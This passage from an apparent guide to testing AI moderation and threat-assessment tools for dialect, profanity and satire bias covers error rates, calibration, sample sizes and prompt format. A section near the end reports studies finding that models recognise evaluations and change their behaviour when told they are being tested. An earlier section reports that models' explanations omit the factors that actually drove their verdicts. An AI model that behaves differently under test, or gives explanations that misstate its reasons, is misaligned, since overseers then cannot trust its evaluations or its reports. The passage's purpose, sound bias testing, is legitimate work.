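| AAE | 15, 20, 30, 55 | 60 | 75, 90 |
| Satirical | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 | 15, 35 |

A tester can calculate five things from these scores:

- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the model flags.
- The gap is a style's false-positive rate minus the rate for plain messages.
- The flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which the plain version and the other version get different verdicts. It covers all seven messages.
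- The ranking score compares every serious message with every harmless one in the same style, and counts how often the serious one scores higher. Random scores would achieve this half the time.
- Calibration is the match between scores and reality. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the messages that it scores at 70 are serious. There are too few messages here to check that properly, so the table uses a rough substitute. Without the ambiguous message, a third of the messages in each style are serious, so the average score should be about 33.

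| Style | False-positive rate | Gap | Flip rate | Ranking score | Average score minus 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | – | – | 8 of 8 | +2 |
| Blunt | 0% | 0 | 0 of 7 | 8 of 8 | +4 |
| Profane | 50% | +50 points | 3 of 7 | 8 of 8 | +29 |
| AAE | 25% | +25 points | 2 of 7 | 8 of 8 | +14 |
| Satirical | 0% | 0 | 2 of 7 | 4 of 8 | −8 |

The model is right about 25 of the 30 messages that have a correct label (83%), but it has two serious faults that this percentage doesn't show.

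Among profane messages, the model scores every serious message above every harmless one, but it still flags half of the harmless ones because swearing raises the scores. Raising the threshold to 72 would clear the harmless messages, but the model would then miss one serious message in plain English and another in blunt English.

With satire, the model has no false positives and no gap, but it misses both serious messages and ranks no better than chance. Its flip rate is the same as for AAE, even though it rates two AAE messages as more dangerous than their plain versions and two dangerous satirical messages as harmless. A tester should therefore also record the direction of each flip.

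The average score for satire is only 8 points too low, a smaller error than for AAE. But a model can be well calibrated and still be useless for this purpose. A model that scored every message at 33 would be almost perfectly calibrated on this test but would never distinguish a serious message from a harmless one.

Real moderation models show similar contradictions. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran models on nearly 1,400 texts, about half of them harmful, from seven safety tests. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B was the best calibrated but missed 54% of the harmful texts, while Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Hu then reduced the calibration errors of six models by a factor of 2.8 to 6 by adjusting one number in each, without changing any verdicts. *RefusalBench* (2026) found a similar problem with refusals of biology questions. Kimi K2.6 refused the most often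 of the models studied but barely separated dangerous requests from legitimate ones.

A model that is well calibrated in a test also won't stay well calibrated in a school, where serious messages are much rarer. If a third of the test messages are serious, a well-calibrated score of 80 raises the odds that a message is serious from 1:2 to 4:1, a likelihood ratio of 8. If only one message in 1,000 is serious, the same ratio gives a chance of about 0.8% that the message is serious.

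### How many messages a test needs

Four harmless messages per style are far too few. Suppose that a model's true false-positive rate is 2% for plain English and 4% for AAE, so that it wrongly flags AAE speakers twice as often. A tester who uses different messages for each style, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, needs this many harmless messages in each:

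(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. With 1,140 messages in each group, the model would flag about 23 in plain English and 46 in AAE.

Matched pairs usually need fewer messages, because both versions share a scenario. The tester can use McNemar's test, which compares how many pairs switch verdict in each direction. If changing the style switches 3% of pairs from cleared to flagged and 1% the other way, about 780 pairs are enough.

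Comparing four styles with plain English takes four tests, and each could show a false difference by chance. A common correction is to divide the 5% significance level by four, which raises the required sample size from 1,140 to about 1,620. Serious messages need a separate calculation, and telling a 10% miss rate from a 20% one takes about 200 serious messages per style.

These figures are valid only if the scenarios are really different. Changing the names in one complaint 1,000 times would produce 1,000 messages but hardly any new evidence. HateCheck began with 3,901 sentences, 3,495 of them from 460 templates, so the sentence count overstates its independent evidence.

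### One message at a time, or two

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* found that models show more dialect bias when both halves of a matched pair are in the same prompt, even though a model could then detect that the messages mean the same thing. Combining the halves could save a tester time, but it can also make the model less fair.

The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each of which a crowd worker had rewritten in Standard American English. Three models (Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model) rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including aggression, rudeness and intelligence. They rated each tweet both alone and beside its counterpart. The models repeated the ratings five times, and the researchers kept the most common answer.

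The study measured bias with Cohen's *d*, the average difference between the two ratings in a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Even when the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the AAE versions worse on almost every trait. *d* was between 0.59 and 0.69, a moderate effect, for how articulate a tweet was, and below 0.2 for determination. When the models saw both versions side by side, the differences grew on most traits, and *d* rose by 52% on average in DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialects in the side-by-side prompt widened the differences further in DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model.

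Some other versions of Llama did not show this increase consistently, and the researchers warn that ratings of tweets do not translate directly into real decisions. They tried to correct the bias by training Llama to give each AAE tweet the rating it had given the SAE version. When Llama then rated tweets individually, the bias shrank on half of the traits but grew on aggression and rudeness, which matter most for threat assessment.

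A tester should therefore present messages to the model the way its users will. If a school will paste in one message at a time, the tester should put each half of a pair in a separate conversation and compare the answers afterwards. If a platform will have the model rank a queue of flagged messages, the test should use queues that mix dialects, because testing one message at a time could understate the bias.

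The study also shows why to measure the flip rate as well as the gap. When the models rated tweets alone, Llama's average differences between the dialects were mostly small, yet its two ratings for the same pair tended to be further apart than the other models'. Differences in opposite directions cancel out in an average, even though each one means the model judged someone by their dialect.

### Misleading test messages

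Converting SAE into AAE by machine is easy, but testing with the converted text can understate the effect of the real dialect or, as Mire and colleagues' tests of reward models suggest, overstate it. It is safer to have AAE speakers rewrite the text, as they did with about 1,200 reasoning problems for *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, 2025). Almost all of the widely used models in that study handled the AAE versions less reliably.

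Translating real AAE into SAE creates a different problem, because the translation may change the meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* translated 17,479 tweets into SAE and then back into AAE. It treated matching labels from a model for the original and the back-translation as a sign that the meaning had survived. Among posts that passed this check, the six models still gave the SAE version a different sentiment label 13% to 48% of the time, so translation errors explained only a small part of the disagreement. A threat-assessment test could use the same check, and AAE speakers could write the original versions of half the scenarios so that SAE is not always the starting point.

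Somebody also has to read every message labeled harmless in the test to check that it is. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran a toxicity classifier on 10,000 tweets in each dialect and counted every flag as a false positive. The false positive rate was higher for African American English at nearly every threshold, but Ghimire acknowledges that some of the tweets may have been toxic. The two sets also contained different tweets, so differences in content could explain some of the gap.

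HateCheck leaves out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. A tester can include satire by giving the model each satirical message twice, once alone and once with the conversation around it. "Too little to judge" may be the right answer to the message alone. The verdict should become more definite when the conversation shows that everyone was joking or that the target was frightened.

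### What a model's explanations leave out

Reading a few of a model's explanations is quicker than running hundreds of matched pairs, but an explanation may omit what changed the verdict. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues had seven models decide on job, loan and university applications, changing one detail at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion as a reason in only 12% of the responses where the decision changed. They also found cases where a model responded to the formality of the writing without citing it.

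In many other cases the models did cite the detail that had influenced them, so explanations have some value. But *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found only a limited correlation, below 0.6, between bias in five models' reasoning and bias in their answers. Even if a model writes that it has ignored the swearing, the tester should check whether removing the swear words changes the verdict.

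### When a model recognises the test

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that leading models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. This would be a problem if models judged people more carefully during tests than in real use. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, measured which pronouns six open models expected for people with features such as a moustache or long hair. When the prompt sounded like a test or mentioned gender, the models tended to favour "they" more and "he" less.

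*Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models' own values bias their answers. Adding a sentence to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation sharply reduced the bias in almost every model. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were being tested, which suggests that recognizing a test matters less.

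It is safest to test with the tool's real prompt and realistic messages, including typing errors, and without mentioning bias. The tester can then repeat part of the test with an added sentence saying that it is an evaluation. If the bias shrinks, the model probably wasn't responding to the ordinary prompts as a test, so the original results are more believable. If nothing changes, the model may have detected the test from the start, or detecting it may not affect its answers.

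### No record of what the writers did

The grid's hardest problem is that its messages are invented, so its labels are expert opinions that can't be checked against what the writers did next. A model that passes every part of the test agrees with those experts, as the models in Riedman's study broadly agreed with police officers, but the experts could be wrong about which messages precede violence. Myers and Gao point out that people often disagree even about which online content is violent. The test can still rule out a model whose verdicts change when only the dialect changes, because such a model is unfair whatever the writers would have done.

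To measure accuracy about violence, researchers would need a follow-up study along these lines:

1. Collect the messages of everyone referred to a group of threat assessment teams, including people whom the teams clear, so that the study can count false positives.
2. Let the teams work as usual, and record any protective action they take, since it may prevent an attack.
3. Follow everyone for the same length of time, perhaps two years. Record threats, approaches, attempted attacks and injuries separately, using staff who don't know how the teams rated each person.
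4. Run the model on the stored messages only after the follow-up ends, so that nobody has to ignore a warning for the sake of the research. The model's training data must end before the study begins, or it may recognise an attacker from the news.
5. Have people who know the dialects record the style of each message, then compare the model's errors between groups.

Such a study would provide the sound comparison between violent and non-violent writers that the VISOR-P checklist requires. It would also have to protect the privacy of many people who had done nothing wrong, some of them children.

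The study's size would depend on the kind of violence being predicted. At the rates in Kerere and colleagues' Florida study, about 920 assessments would be enough to observe 100 attacks, most of them minor, but observing 100 serious injuries would take about 37,000. Planned killings are so much rarer that even a study of that size might include only a few, or none. Researchers could realistically measure how well a model predicts fights and serious assaults, but they would have little evidence of whether it could predict a massacre.
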